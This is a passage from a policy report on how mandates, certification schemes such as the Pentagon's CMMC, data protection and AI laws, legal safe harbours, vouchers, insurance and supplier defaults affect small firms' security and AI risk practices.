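But St. James's Place had no control group. Attackers may have turned to other targets after 2023, and the company was also giving its partners more support with security, which could have reduced incidents by itself. If it introduced the rule after an unusually bad year, incidents would probably have fallen anyway. The percentage also means little if there were few incidents. Since 2,800 firms can't all be audited at once, the company could still compare partners that certified early with those still waiting.

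In the year to May 2023, IASME recorded 8,407 Plus certificates across the UK, so one company's rule could add a third to that total if every partner complied. The company has more power over its partners than most buyers have over the firms they deal with, because a partner that refuses may lose the brand it trades under.

A national franchise of lettings agencies would be in a similar position with AI. It could require each branch to name the person who reads the assistant's drafts, then send a few trick enquiries to check that the person is reading them. The branch could comply without understanding the AI RMF.

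### The Pentagon's certification programme

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, has tried compulsory standards on a far larger scale. It buys from about 200,000 companies, roughly three quarters of them small. Many hold controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings, which is not secret but must not become public. For about a decade, their contracts have required them to follow a NIST standard with 110 security requirements, which is separate from the voluntary NIST CSF.

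For years the department mostly took contractors' word that they complied. Its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not apply the requirements consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). A 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in breach, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Ten contractors are too few to give a rate for the industry, but the reviews show that contractual duties did not produce the required practices when nobody checked, even at firms that knew they were handling military information.

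The department's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which adds checking to rules that mostly existed already. It has three levels:

| Level | Information the firm holds | Requirements | Who checks, under the full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The firm itself or, for defence-related information, an outside assessor, every three years |
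| 3 | The most critical of that information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

Firms must also confirm each year that they still comply. The department expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, which has fifteen basic measures.

#### What it costs

The department's own estimates, published with the 2024 rule, cover assessment and the paperwork around it:

| | Small firm | Larger firm |
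|---|---|---|
| Level 1, own assessment, per year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2, own assessment, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2, outside assessment, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |

Under the US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), an outside assessment is estimated to cost a small firm nearly 90% of what it costs a larger one. That is about $2,100 per employee for a firm with 50 employees and $24 per employee for a firm with 5,000. The estimates for Level 1 are higher for small firms than for larger ones, because the department assumed small firms would hire outside help. According to CSIS, only about $31,000 of a small firm's bill for its first Level 2 assessment goes to the assessor, and the rest pays for preparation, documents and staff time.

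These estimates leave out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, on the grounds that contractors should have met them years ago. The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) included more costs and put the maximum total for a small firm at about $593,800 per certification. Most of the difference is spending on things such as new systems, encryption and security staff, some of which recurs every year.

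A firm facing a bill near that ceiling has probably been declaring compliance without having it. One can fairly read this as proof that the programme is ruinously expensive or that it was needed, because the standard costs a lot for a small firm to meet and self-assessment had hidden how many firms had not met it.

Contractors also differ in how they can recover the cost of complying. One that the government reimburses for its costs may be able to claim some of it back, while one on a fixed price has to build it into its next bid. A newcomer has to pay for systems and an assessment before it wins a contract, so the rule favours firms that already supply the department.

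#### How many have certified

According to Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*, the body that accredits the assessors reported 896 final and 36 conditional Level 2 certificates in February 2026. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* gives the count a few months later as 1,042, or 1.4% of the companies said to need one. In a June press release on Business Wire, another compliance vendor put the number needing Level 2 at 118,000, which would make the share 0.9%. Vendors gain from alarming figures, but on either estimate about 99% of these companies had no certificate. Many of them may meet the requirements and be waiting for an assessment.

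There were too few assessors. GAO counted 92 approved assessment organisations at the end of 2025. To certify 76,598 companies every three years, each would have to complete about 280 assessments a year, more than one every working day. GAO warned that the department had no documented plan for a shortage and that granting firms waivers could defeat the programme's purpose. Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks* describes a 2025 audit, which concluded that the department was also not vetting the assessors properly.

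If governments suddenly required deployers to follow ISO/IEC 42001, the same bottleneck would occur, and it would probably be worse because AI practice is harder to check than security settings.

#### The pause

Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and allows firms to assess themselves. Phase II, due a year later, would have required outside assessments for many contracts. Government assessments for Level 3 were to follow in November 2027, and full coverage in November 2028.

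On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended everything in CMMC after Phase I and ordered a 60-day review. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) gives the burden on small and non-traditional suppliers as the main reason. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly, in a memorandum quoted in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026). The underlying security duties still apply, and the government still inspects some firms itself. The department's programme page gives no new date for Phase II.

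The announcement also claims that CMMC compliance was forcing innovative companies out of the defence industry. Any such departures are hard to attribute to mandatory outside assessment, which was not yet widely required, although some programme offices had asked for it early. Large contractors had also been demanding Level 2 from subcontractors that held no controlled information, in case they needed it later. Firms may have left because of those demands, the old security requirements or the expected new rule, and each cause would need a different remedy.

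Davies said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its consultation and that over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). Internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, citing an investigation by Federal News Network, reports that respondents in those summaries often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and not knowing which information they had to protect. Some also complained about assessors' fees. Firms with complaints tend to be the ones that answer consultations, so the responses are weak evidence of how common each problem is. But the range of complaints suggests that abolishing the outside assessment would remove only part of the cost.

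The department's task force has since set out options, including clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other frameworks, and a narrower restart of Phase II. None had been approved by the end of October.

Supporters of certification object that the pause returns the industry to the arrangement that failed. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argues that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. Others would rather judge firms by security outcomes than by certificates, according to MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future*. Davies herself wants less reliance on an assessment made at a single point in time, which is reasonable when a certificate lasts three years.

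Many contractors seem to be going ahead despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by the assessment firm Redspin were still working towards CMMC Level 2 or already had it. Firms that answer an assessor's survey are likely to be keener on certification than others, so if the pause lasts, it will probably widen the gap between them and the rest.

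Free help has not closed the gap either. Project Spectrum, the department's advice service for small and medium-sized suppliers, had 21,535 participating companies in July 2025, at most about one in seven of the roughly 150,000 small companies in the industry.

### What data protection law did to small firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied legal duty of this kind. It applies to organisations of any size that handle personal data, and regulators can fine those that break it.

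The GDPR seems to have prompted more businesses to act than government advice has. In the Breaches Survey of 2019, the first after the GDPR took effect, 30% of UK businesses said they had changed their security policies or processes because of it, and the share with a written security policy rose from 27% to 33% in a year. In the latest survey, only about one business in five said they had changed anything because of government security guidance. The comparison is rough because the two questions differ and respondents judged their own reasons. Some businesses may also have a written policy that they don't use.

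Seventy per cent had changed nothing. Some were presumably careful already, but others may not have known they needed to change anything. In the trial that notified websites of data protection faults, many owners fixed the fault once they were told about it. Like guidance, a law can therefore fail to reach a small firm because nobody there knows it applies.

Economists have concentrated on the GDPR's harms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Nearly all the apps were on sale in the EU, so there was almost no unaffected group for comparison, and other changes to the store may account for some of the fall.

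Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites' use of outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

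Studies of company accounts and computing records found similar effects. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, estimated that companies exposed to the GDPR lost 8% of their profits on average. Small technology companies lost nearly twice that, while large ones were relatively unaffected. Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, compared EU and US customers of a cloud provider and found that the EU firms came to store 26% less data. They calculated that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

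Together, these findings are good evidence that a uniform rule can burden small firms more than large ones and help the largest suppliers, at least for a while. But most of the evidence concerns companies whose business is data. A lettings agency that keeps tenants' details in a spreadsheet has far less to change to comply than an advertising network does, just as an agency with one AI assistant has less to change than the company that built it.

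None of these studies measured whether the surviving small firms looked after people's data better. When small firms close, the share with safeguards can rise even if no firm has improved. For example, if 40 of 100 small firms have a safeguard and 20 of the other 60 close, the share rises from 40% to 50%. Customers of the closed firms benefit if they move to a more careful firm, but lose out if nobody else offers the service.

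### NIS2 and the 50-employee line

The EU's NIS2 security directive generally covers organisations with 50 or more employees in 18 sectors, such as energy, health and digital services, and leaves out most smaller ones. Covered organisations must manage their security risks and report serious incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Their directors must approve the security measures and can be held liable for failures.

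Most evidence so far on the effects of the EU's NIS2 directive consists of forecasts. The European Commission expected newly covered organisations to raise their spending on IT security by up to 22% in the first years. In *NIS Investments* (2024), a survey of 1,350 organisations by the EU's cyber security agency, 89% expected to need more security staff. Of the small and medium-sized organisations, 34% said they could not ask for the extra budget.

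Governments were also slow to write the directive into national law. They had until October 2024, and a month later the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states because they hadn't fully done it. Germany's law came into force only in December 2025. Because of the delay, economists could compare firms in countries that acted on time with similar firms in countries that didn't. They could also compare firms on either side of the size threshold, such as those with 45 and 55 employees, though some firms may avoid hiring to stay below it.

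A small firm outside the directive may still be affected by it, because covered organisations have to manage risks from their direct suppliers, and the easiest way is to send a questionnaire or ask for a certificate. Level 2 spread this way to US defence subcontractors that didn't need it. A firm of 30 people with no large customers faces no requirements from either the regulator or a buyer.

### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

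The EU AI Act (2024) decides who has duties mainly by what an AI system does, not by how many people the deployer employs. Its heaviest duties on deployers apply to "high-risk" uses, which include sorting job applications, judging people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. A deployer of such a system has to:

- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system performs
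- give the job of overseeing it to people with the competence, training and authority to do so
- make sure that the data it feeds in, where it controls them, are relevant
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell its workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them
- report serious incidents, and stop using the system if it appears dangerous

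Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. The requirement that overseers have authority addresses the weakness in the lending simulation, where staff who understood a problem could not get anyone to act on it. But a law can't ensure that reviewers notice mistakes, and Green's review of oversight policies gives reason to doubt that they will.

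A twelve-person agency in Dublin would have all of these duties if it used AI to sort job applicants or score tenants' credit. It would have hardly any for an assistant that drafts letters to tenants, because that use is not on the high-risk list. The Act therefore does little for a tenant who moves out a month early because the assistant got the notice period wrong. The list matches duties to potential harm much better than a headcount would, but it misses ordinary mistakes with serious results.

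#### Concessions and dates

The Act's concessions to small firms mostly benefit those that build AI. They include simpler technical documents, lower fees for conformity assessments and priority access to sandboxes, where a firm can test a system under a regulator's supervision. For deployers, the most valuable concession is probably the lower cap on fines. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for a small or medium-sized firm the limit is whichever is lower. An agency with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €30,000.

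In its original proposal, the Commission estimated that human oversight would cost a deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or roughly €400 to €670 per employee at the Dublin agency. The estimate dates from 2021, before language models were common in offices, and the real cost depends on how many decisions somebody has to check.

Bans on a few uses, such as reading employees' emotions at work, have applied since February 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due in August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The amendments also extend some of the concessions for small firms to companies with up to 750 employees.

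Supporters of the delay pointed out that the technical standards for compliance were not ready, so small firms would have had to pay lawyers to guess what the law required. Opponents replied that people denied jobs and loans by these systems would go without protection for another sixteen months. Mature deployers can use the extra time to prepare, but laggards may not start until 2027, so the gap could widen before the law can narrow it.

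A quieter dispute concerned training. Since February 2025 the Act has required all deployers, regardless of size or how they use AI, to ensure that their staff know enough about AI to use it properly. It is the only duty in the Act that clearly covers the agency's letters. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that governments encourage such training instead of requiring firms to provide it. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion two months later. Removing the duty would save small firms some money, but probably less than it seems, because the Act sets no specific fine for breaching it and many firms have presumably never heard of it.

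### Exempting small firms

A law that exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees would leave out about 94% of the UK businesses that use AI, since about 19,000 of the roughly 300,000 have 50 or more. Colorado's AI Act, as legislators passed it in 2024 before postponing it, exempted most deployers with fewer than 50 employees from running a risk-management programme and writing impact assessments.

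The case for exempting small firms rests mainly on fixed costs. The Pentagon's figures show that a small firm pays almost as much as a large one for the same assessment, and research on the GDPR suggests that such costs can push small firms out and leave more of the market to a few big ones. A shortage of auditors adds to the disadvantage, because firms with money and contacts will get appointments first. Compliance also takes money from other work. If the agency spends £5,000 on documents, it has £5,000 less to pay somebody to read its letters.

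Opponents of exemptions argue that people suffer the same harm whatever the size of the firm. Attackers can also reach a large firm through a small supplier, which is why the Pentagon didn't want to exempt small contractors that hold weapons data. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) stresses that self-assessment, the usual compromise for small firms, is not the same as independent checking. The least prepared firms are also the least likely to act without a rule. In the UK evaluation, all the organisations that thought security unimportant were micro businesses, though there were only about eleven of them.

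Much of the cost in these examples comes from proving compliance and from long lists of requirements, so there are options between full duties and none. Level 1 of the Pentagon's programme requires fifteen basic measures of every supplier and is estimated to cost about a twentieth as much as a Level 2 certificate. Because Level 1 recurs annually, the estimate rises to nearly $18,000 over three years, or about a sixth of the Level 2 cost. An equivalent for AI deployers might require them to keep a list of the AI tools they use, name a person who can switch those tools off, and have somebody check what goes out to customers.

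Without inspection, a short list may work no better than the Pentagon's ten years of self-declaration. Regulators can't visit 300,000 firms, but they could test a random sample each year and publish the results, as the Indian researchers did when they rechecked the pollution auditors' readings. For AI, a few trick enquiries might be enough, and the regulator, rather than the agency, would pay for them.

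## Subsidies, legal protection and insurance: evidence on incentives

Governments and insurers can also encourage safer choices without requiring them, by offering a legal defence, a voucher or insurance cover. The main risk is deadweight, the economists' term for rewards that go to organisations that would have acted anyway. If 100 firms claim a reward for following a framework and 90 already followed it, the policy has changed the behaviour of only ten.

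### A defence for firms that follow a framework

Ohio's security law grew out of a 2012 data breach at the insurer Nationwide. According to *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026), nobody in the settlement talks could say what "reasonable" security was. The state's attorney general set up a group of experts, which proposed giving businesses an economic reason to improve their security instead of trying to frighten them.

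The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, passed in 2018, gives an Ohio company a defence if hackers steal its customer files and a customer sues it for failing to take reasonable precautions. The company can defeat the claim by showing that it had a written security programme, followed it, and kept it in reasonable conformity with a recognised framework, such as the NIST CSF or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. How extensive the programme must be depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. When a framework changes, the company has a year to update its programme.

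The defence doesn't cover claims for breach of contract or of other statutes. The company also has to prove that it qualifies, which may be hard because many frameworks are general and offer no certification, as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* pointed out.

Several states copied Ohio, and others protect companies in different ways. The table uses the list in Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026).

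| State (year in force) | What the company gains | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018), Utah (2021), Iowa (2023) | A defence against certain lawsuits | Follow a recognised framework |
| Oklahoma (2026) | A defence, and no civil penalties, under the state's breach law | Use reasonable safeguards and report breaches |
| Connecticut (2021), Texas (2025) | No punitive damages | Follow a recognised framework |
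| Tennessee (2024), Nebraska (2025) | No class actions | Avoid gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Nevada (2010) | No damages | Follow the card-payment security standard, or encrypt data |

Nebraska's law gives companies immunity from class actions without requiring them to follow any framework, as Perkins Coie's *2025 Breach Notification Law Update* notes. Less careful companies therefore get the same protection as careful ones, so the law gives them no incentive to improve.

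The laws modelled on Ohio's have the opposite problem. A company that already follows the NIST CSF can get the defence for little more than the cost of documenting what it does, while a lettings agency in Ohio would first have to build a programme. When states began copying the law, lawyers told Law.com that some companies might ignore the offer to avoid the extra work (*As States Offer Data Breach 'Safe Harbors,' Not All Companies Are Receptive*, reposted by Dissent, 2021).

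Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* objected that the law gives companies a way to avoid compensating breach victims and encourages a race to the bottom. If a company would have followed the framework anyway, the legal protection is deadweight, and its customers lose a possible claim without gaining any extra security.

There is little evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. In Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick*, Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, which supports these laws, said it was unclear how many companies were improving their security in response. A sponsor of Ohio's law knew of no case that had tested it, and Curtiss found in 2026 that the laws remained untested in court. No study seems to have compared the use of frameworks in Ohio with their use elsewhere. Because states passed these laws in different years, economists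 could make that comparison if they had a yearly count of framework users by state.

Studies of laws that require companies to tell customers about a breach have produced conflicting results. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) estimated that these laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%, while Vaaler (2024) concluded that the laws had apparently failed to meet their goals.

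#### Versions for smaller firms

Iowa tried to replace judgement with a formula. A company's programme is big enough if it costs at least as much to run as the company's "maximum probable loss", which is the damage a breach could do multiplied by its probability. An agency with a 5% chance of losing $200,000 would have to spend $10,000. The formula is easier to understand than a list of factors, but few small firms can estimate the probability, and Curtiss warns that a company could choose figures to keep its spending down.

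Connecticut gives companies six months to catch up with a revised framework, whatever their resources, while Ohio gives them a year. Curtiss thinks some smaller organisations may find Connecticut's deadline impossible to meet and not try.

The Texas law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program*, a firm with fewer than 20 employees needs only simplified measures, including password policies and suitable staff training, which a twelve-person agency could manage. A firm with 20 to 99 must meet a published list of basic controls, and one with 100 to 249 must follow a full framework.

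The Texas law offers only a small reward, however. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* calls it the weakest of the state laws because a qualifying firm escapes only exemplary damages, which courts award as punishment. Texas courts generally award these only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, so a firm that trains its staff and keeps to a password policy would rarely face them anyway. Laggards could therefore earn the Texas protection but would hardly need it, while they will struggle to qualify for Ohio's more valuable defence.

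### Legal protection tied to AI frameworks

Texas has a separate AI law, in force since January 2026. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* bars courts from finding a company liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile. Substantial compliance with another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk framework also qualifies, which presumably includes ISO/IEC 42001.

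A deployer can get the same protection without any framework if it learns of the violation from its own testing or a complaint. It also has 60 days after the attorney general's notice to fix a violation before facing any penalty.

The law's bans on private companies mostly concern deliberate acts, such as building or using AI to encourage suicide or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. An agency whose AI assistant gets a tenant's notice period wrong hasn't broken the law, so it needs no defense under it and the law gives it no reason to read the NIST profile.

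Colorado's 2024 AI Act made the strongest link between following a framework and legal protection. According to the text reproduced by IRMI, an insurance publisher, the Act gave a defence to a deployer that found and cured its own violation and otherwise complied with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. It also accepted equivalent frameworks.

No deployer used that defence. The legislature postponed the Act to June 2026 and then replaced it with a new law, which the governor signed on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law drops the risk-management programmes, impact assessments and affirmative defences (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). Companies that had prepared for the old Act must now decide whether to keep procedures that no longer give them a legal defence. Those companies were probably among the better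 prepared, so the repeal penalised early movers, and other deployers may be slower to act the next time a state promises a reward.

From January 2027, Colorado deployers must instead tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, such as one on a job or housing, and explain the AI's role if the decision goes against them. People can then ask for a review by someone who has the authority to change the decision and doesn't simply defer to the AI, but only where this is commercially reasonable. A Denver rental agency that used AI to score applicants for a flat would have these duties. Its letter-writing assistant would probably be exempt, because the law excludes language tools that don't contribute to decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

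The January date could still change. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original Act and may challenge its successor. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the October draft rules keep that date and that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding.

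Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must also give most deployers 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. This may help immature deployers more than the old defence would have, because a notice, like the letters to German website owners, identifies a specific fault that a deployer can respond to without a programme. But it helps only if the attorney general finds the fault.

Where following a framework does earn legal protection, qualifying takes considerable work. Baker McKenzie's *The growing importance of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* advises organisations that want to comply to go through every action in NIST's companion Playbook, record whether each is relevant and why, list how they address the relevant ones, fill the gaps and repeat the process regularly. The bank could give this work to its compliance staff, while the agency would have to learn how to do it before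 it could claim any protection.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) proposes more or less the reverse of a safe harbour. People could sue organisations that lost their data after failing to take reasonable precautions, and organisations that lack the money and expertise for security services would get them subsidised. Laggards could be sued whether or not they had read a framework, but many small firms won't know this until somebody sues, so the subsidy is more likely to change what they do.

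### Vouchers and advisers

A small firm can have sound financial reasons for doing little about cyber security. In DSIT's latest Breaches Survey, the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and only about 5% of affected businesses put the cost at £4,000 or more. Users of Cyber Essentials had spent £4,941 on average. The firms' estimates of breach costs leave out most of the cost to their customers, which is the usual argument for a subsidy.

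Some of the best evidence on who uses vouchers comes from a Dutch lottery. In 2004 the government offered small firms vouchers worth up to €7,500 to commission research from public institutes, and about 1,000 firms applied for the 100 available. Maarten Cornet, Björn Vroomen and Marc van der Steeg (2006) compared winners with losers and estimated that, of every ten vouchers, eight paid for a project that would not otherwise have happened, one paid for a project the firm would have commissioned anyway, and one went unused.

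Deadweight was therefore low, but the comparison covers only firms that applied. A voucher may change what those firms do and still not reach firms that are unwilling to apply. The British government's Help to Grow: Digital scheme showed how many firms a voucher can fail to reach. It offered small firms up to £5,000 off approved business software and aimed to reach 100,000 of them, but the government closed it in early 2023, about a year after it opened, because so few had used it.

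Even when a voucher does bring about a project, the effect may not last. In Manchester, Hasan Bakhshi, Stephen Roper and colleagues helped run a randomised trial of £4,000 vouchers for creative services such as design and web development. Six months after their projects, firms with a voucher were more innovative than those without one, but after a year the difference was no longer significant. A single payment is therefore a poor fit for a continuing task such as checking an AI assistant's letters.

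Governments can reduce deadweight by restricting who is eligible. Britain's Growth Vouchers, which ran from 2014 to 2015, paid part of the cost of business advice only for small firms that hadn't bought any in the previous three years. From 2023, the NCSC's funded Cyber Essentials programme selected by sector, giving about 20 hours of expert help to small legal-aid firms and small charities that handled personal data. This directs the money to organisations whose clients have the most to lose. A similar AI scheme might start with small firms that use AI on job applications or medical notes.

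The UK's Cyber Advisor scheme, also launched in 2023, accredits consultants who help smaller organisations put the Cyber Essentials controls in place. The first half-hour is free, and firms usually pay for the rest. There is little evidence on the scheme's clients, but an owner who books a consultation has already decided that security matters, as many users of the NCSC's toolkit had.

American manufacturers have had more substantial support since the late 1980s through the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centres overseen by NIST. The centres advise small and medium-sized factories at subsidised rates, and their advice now covers security. Ronald Jarmin (1999) compared clients with other plants between 1987 and 1992 and estimated that clients' productivity grew between 3.4% and 16% more. He tried to correct for the fact that plants chose whether to become clients,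 and the range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on that correction.

Clifford Lipscomb, Jan Youtie and colleagues (2018) studied later years and found large productivity gains among clients with fewer than 20 employees in every statistical model they used. Clients were also more likely to survive. The gains among the smallest firms are encouraging because, in theory, these firms are least able to absorb advice. But the factories were again volunteers, and the centres were again helping them to make money, whereas checking letters to tenants would not make a firm money.

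### Insurers as gatekeepers

An insurer can refuse to cover a firm, charge it more or decline to pay its claim, so its questions are harder to ignore than advice in a leaflet. An application form typically asks whether the firm uses two-factor authentication, keeps offline backups and installs updates promptly. A firm that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a US electronics manufacturer's policy, saying that the firm had misdescribed its use of two-factor authentication, and the firm agreed to the cancellation.

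Insurance also reaches small firms far better than certification does. DSIT found that 47% of UK businesses had some insurance against cyber risks, including 55% of small businesses and 61% of medium ones, which implies a rate of about 45% among micro businesses. Medium businesses are about 1.4 times as likely as micro businesses to be insured, but they hold about 17 times as many Cyber Essentials certificates per business.

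The share of businesses with cyber insurance overstates insurers' influence, however. In earlier editions of the survey, most insured businesses had cyber cover as part of a wider policy, and about one in ten businesses or fewer had a separate cyber policy. Insurers ask much less of businesses whose cyber cover is bundled with cover for fire and theft.

Research on whether insurers improve security is mixed. A theoretical model by Nikhil Shetty, Galina Schwartz and colleagues (2010) suggests they may not. In the model's competitive market, insurers cannot see how careful each customer is, so insured firms have less reason to take care and security gets worse. Security still gets worse in most cases when insurers can see customers' precautions and write the required ones into the contract, because a firm's precautions also protect others on the same network, and neither the firm nor its insurer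 has a reason to pay for that protection.

Early cyber insurers also demanded little of the firms they covered. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) read policies and pricing rules that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Some insurers set prices largely by a firm's revenue or assets, and asked surprisingly little about its technology in their questionnaires. Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan (2021), of the defence think tank RUSI, concluded that insurance had done less for security than policymakers hoped.

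When losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment, rose sharply, insurers raised prices and began to turn away applicants without basic security controls. Gareth Mott and colleagues (2023) interviewed people in and around the industry and describe insurers gaining real influence over what their customers did. This is the best evidence that insurance can raise standards, but it rests mainly on interviews, and news of the attacks would have led some firms to improve anyway. Prices began to fall again in 2023, and insurers competing for customers have less reason to turn applicants away.

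Refusing to insure a less mature firm doesn't necessarily make it improve. A large company whose lenders or customers insist on cover will install what the insurer asks for, but a lettings agency under no such pressure can go without cover. Strict conditions could then widen the gap, because the mature firms would be safer and insured while the others would be uninsured and no safer.

### Insurance for AI mistakes

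If the agency's AI assistant gives a tenant the wrong notice period and the tenant claims compensation, an ordinary professional liability policy might pay, because many such policies don't mention AI. Insurers are starting to exclude it explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The US insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for several other kinds of liability cover. An exclusion could make a firm more careful, but only if somebody reads the renewal documents, and the agency's owner may sign them without doing so.

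Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters, that pays when an AI tool such as a chatbot performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, combines insurance with audits of AI agents against its own standard. These insurers assess a system before they cover it, which suits developers and large deployers that have test results.

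A condition in the agency's existing insurance policy might reach further. An insurer could agree to cover AI-drafted letters as long as a named person approves each one, and ask about this at every renewal. Every agency it insures would then receive one specific instruction, including those that would never look for guidance. But insurers don't yet have the claims history to know which conditions reduce losses from AI, and an owner can claim to comply without changing anything. If insurers instead excluded AI outright, a tenant who wins a claim may find that the agency has neither the insurance nor the money to pay it.

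## Safety built in by suppliers: evidence on defaults and outsourcing

An insurer's condition works only if somebody at the firm reads it and acts on it, but a supplier can often make the firm safer without anyone there doing so. If the lettings agency's email provider switches on two-factor authentication for every customer, the office manager only has to tap a button on her phone when prompted. The agency needs very little absorptive capacity to benefit, because the supplier has already read the guidance and chosen the setting.

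Defaults also do more for organisations that are behind. If suppliers switched on two-factor authentication for half of the micro and large businesses that did not require it in DSIT's latest survey, the share using it would rise from 43% to 71.5% among micro businesses and from 90% to 95% among large ones, halving the gap from 47 points to 23.5. The gap would narrow slightly even if the default reached half of the large businesses without the measure and only a tenth of the micro ones.

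### Two-factor authentication by default

Since October 2019, Microsoft has switched on a package of "security defaults", including two-factor authentication, for organisations that open a new business account. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reports that by May 2022 the package protected more than 30 million organisations, and that most of them left it on. Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote that many companies had no IT team to act on security advice.

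Microsoft then extended the defaults to older customers, beginning with those that had never changed a security setting, and expected to protect another 60 million accounts. Administrators could accept at once, wait up to 14 days or opt out. Microsoft left customers that still used older login software until later, and some of those are probably laggards too. Still, the defaults reached far more organisations than most guidance does. The NCSC hoped to get its toolkit to 20,000 small organisations, while Microsoft's defaults covered 1,500 times as many organisations worldwide.

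Weinert reported that organisations with the defaults had 80% less compromise than Microsoft's business customers overall. He gave no underlying numbers and did not say whether he counted organisations or accounts. If he counted organisations, size could explain part of the difference, because a new firm with three accounts gives attackers fewer chances than one with 3,000. Some new customers may also have opened an account and hardly used it.

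There is better evidence that two-factor authentication itself works. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), the Microsoft study behind the 99% figure for individual accounts, estimated that attackers broke into 0.0079% of accounts with two-factor authentication and 1.0071% of those without it. This comparison may overstate the effect, because careful organisations may use two-factor authentication more and have fewer break-ins anyway. A second test largely avoids that problem, since an owner's general carefulness makes little difference once an attacker has the password. In 7,861 protected accounts where attackers had the password and tried to use it, the second factor stopped 98.6% of those attempts.

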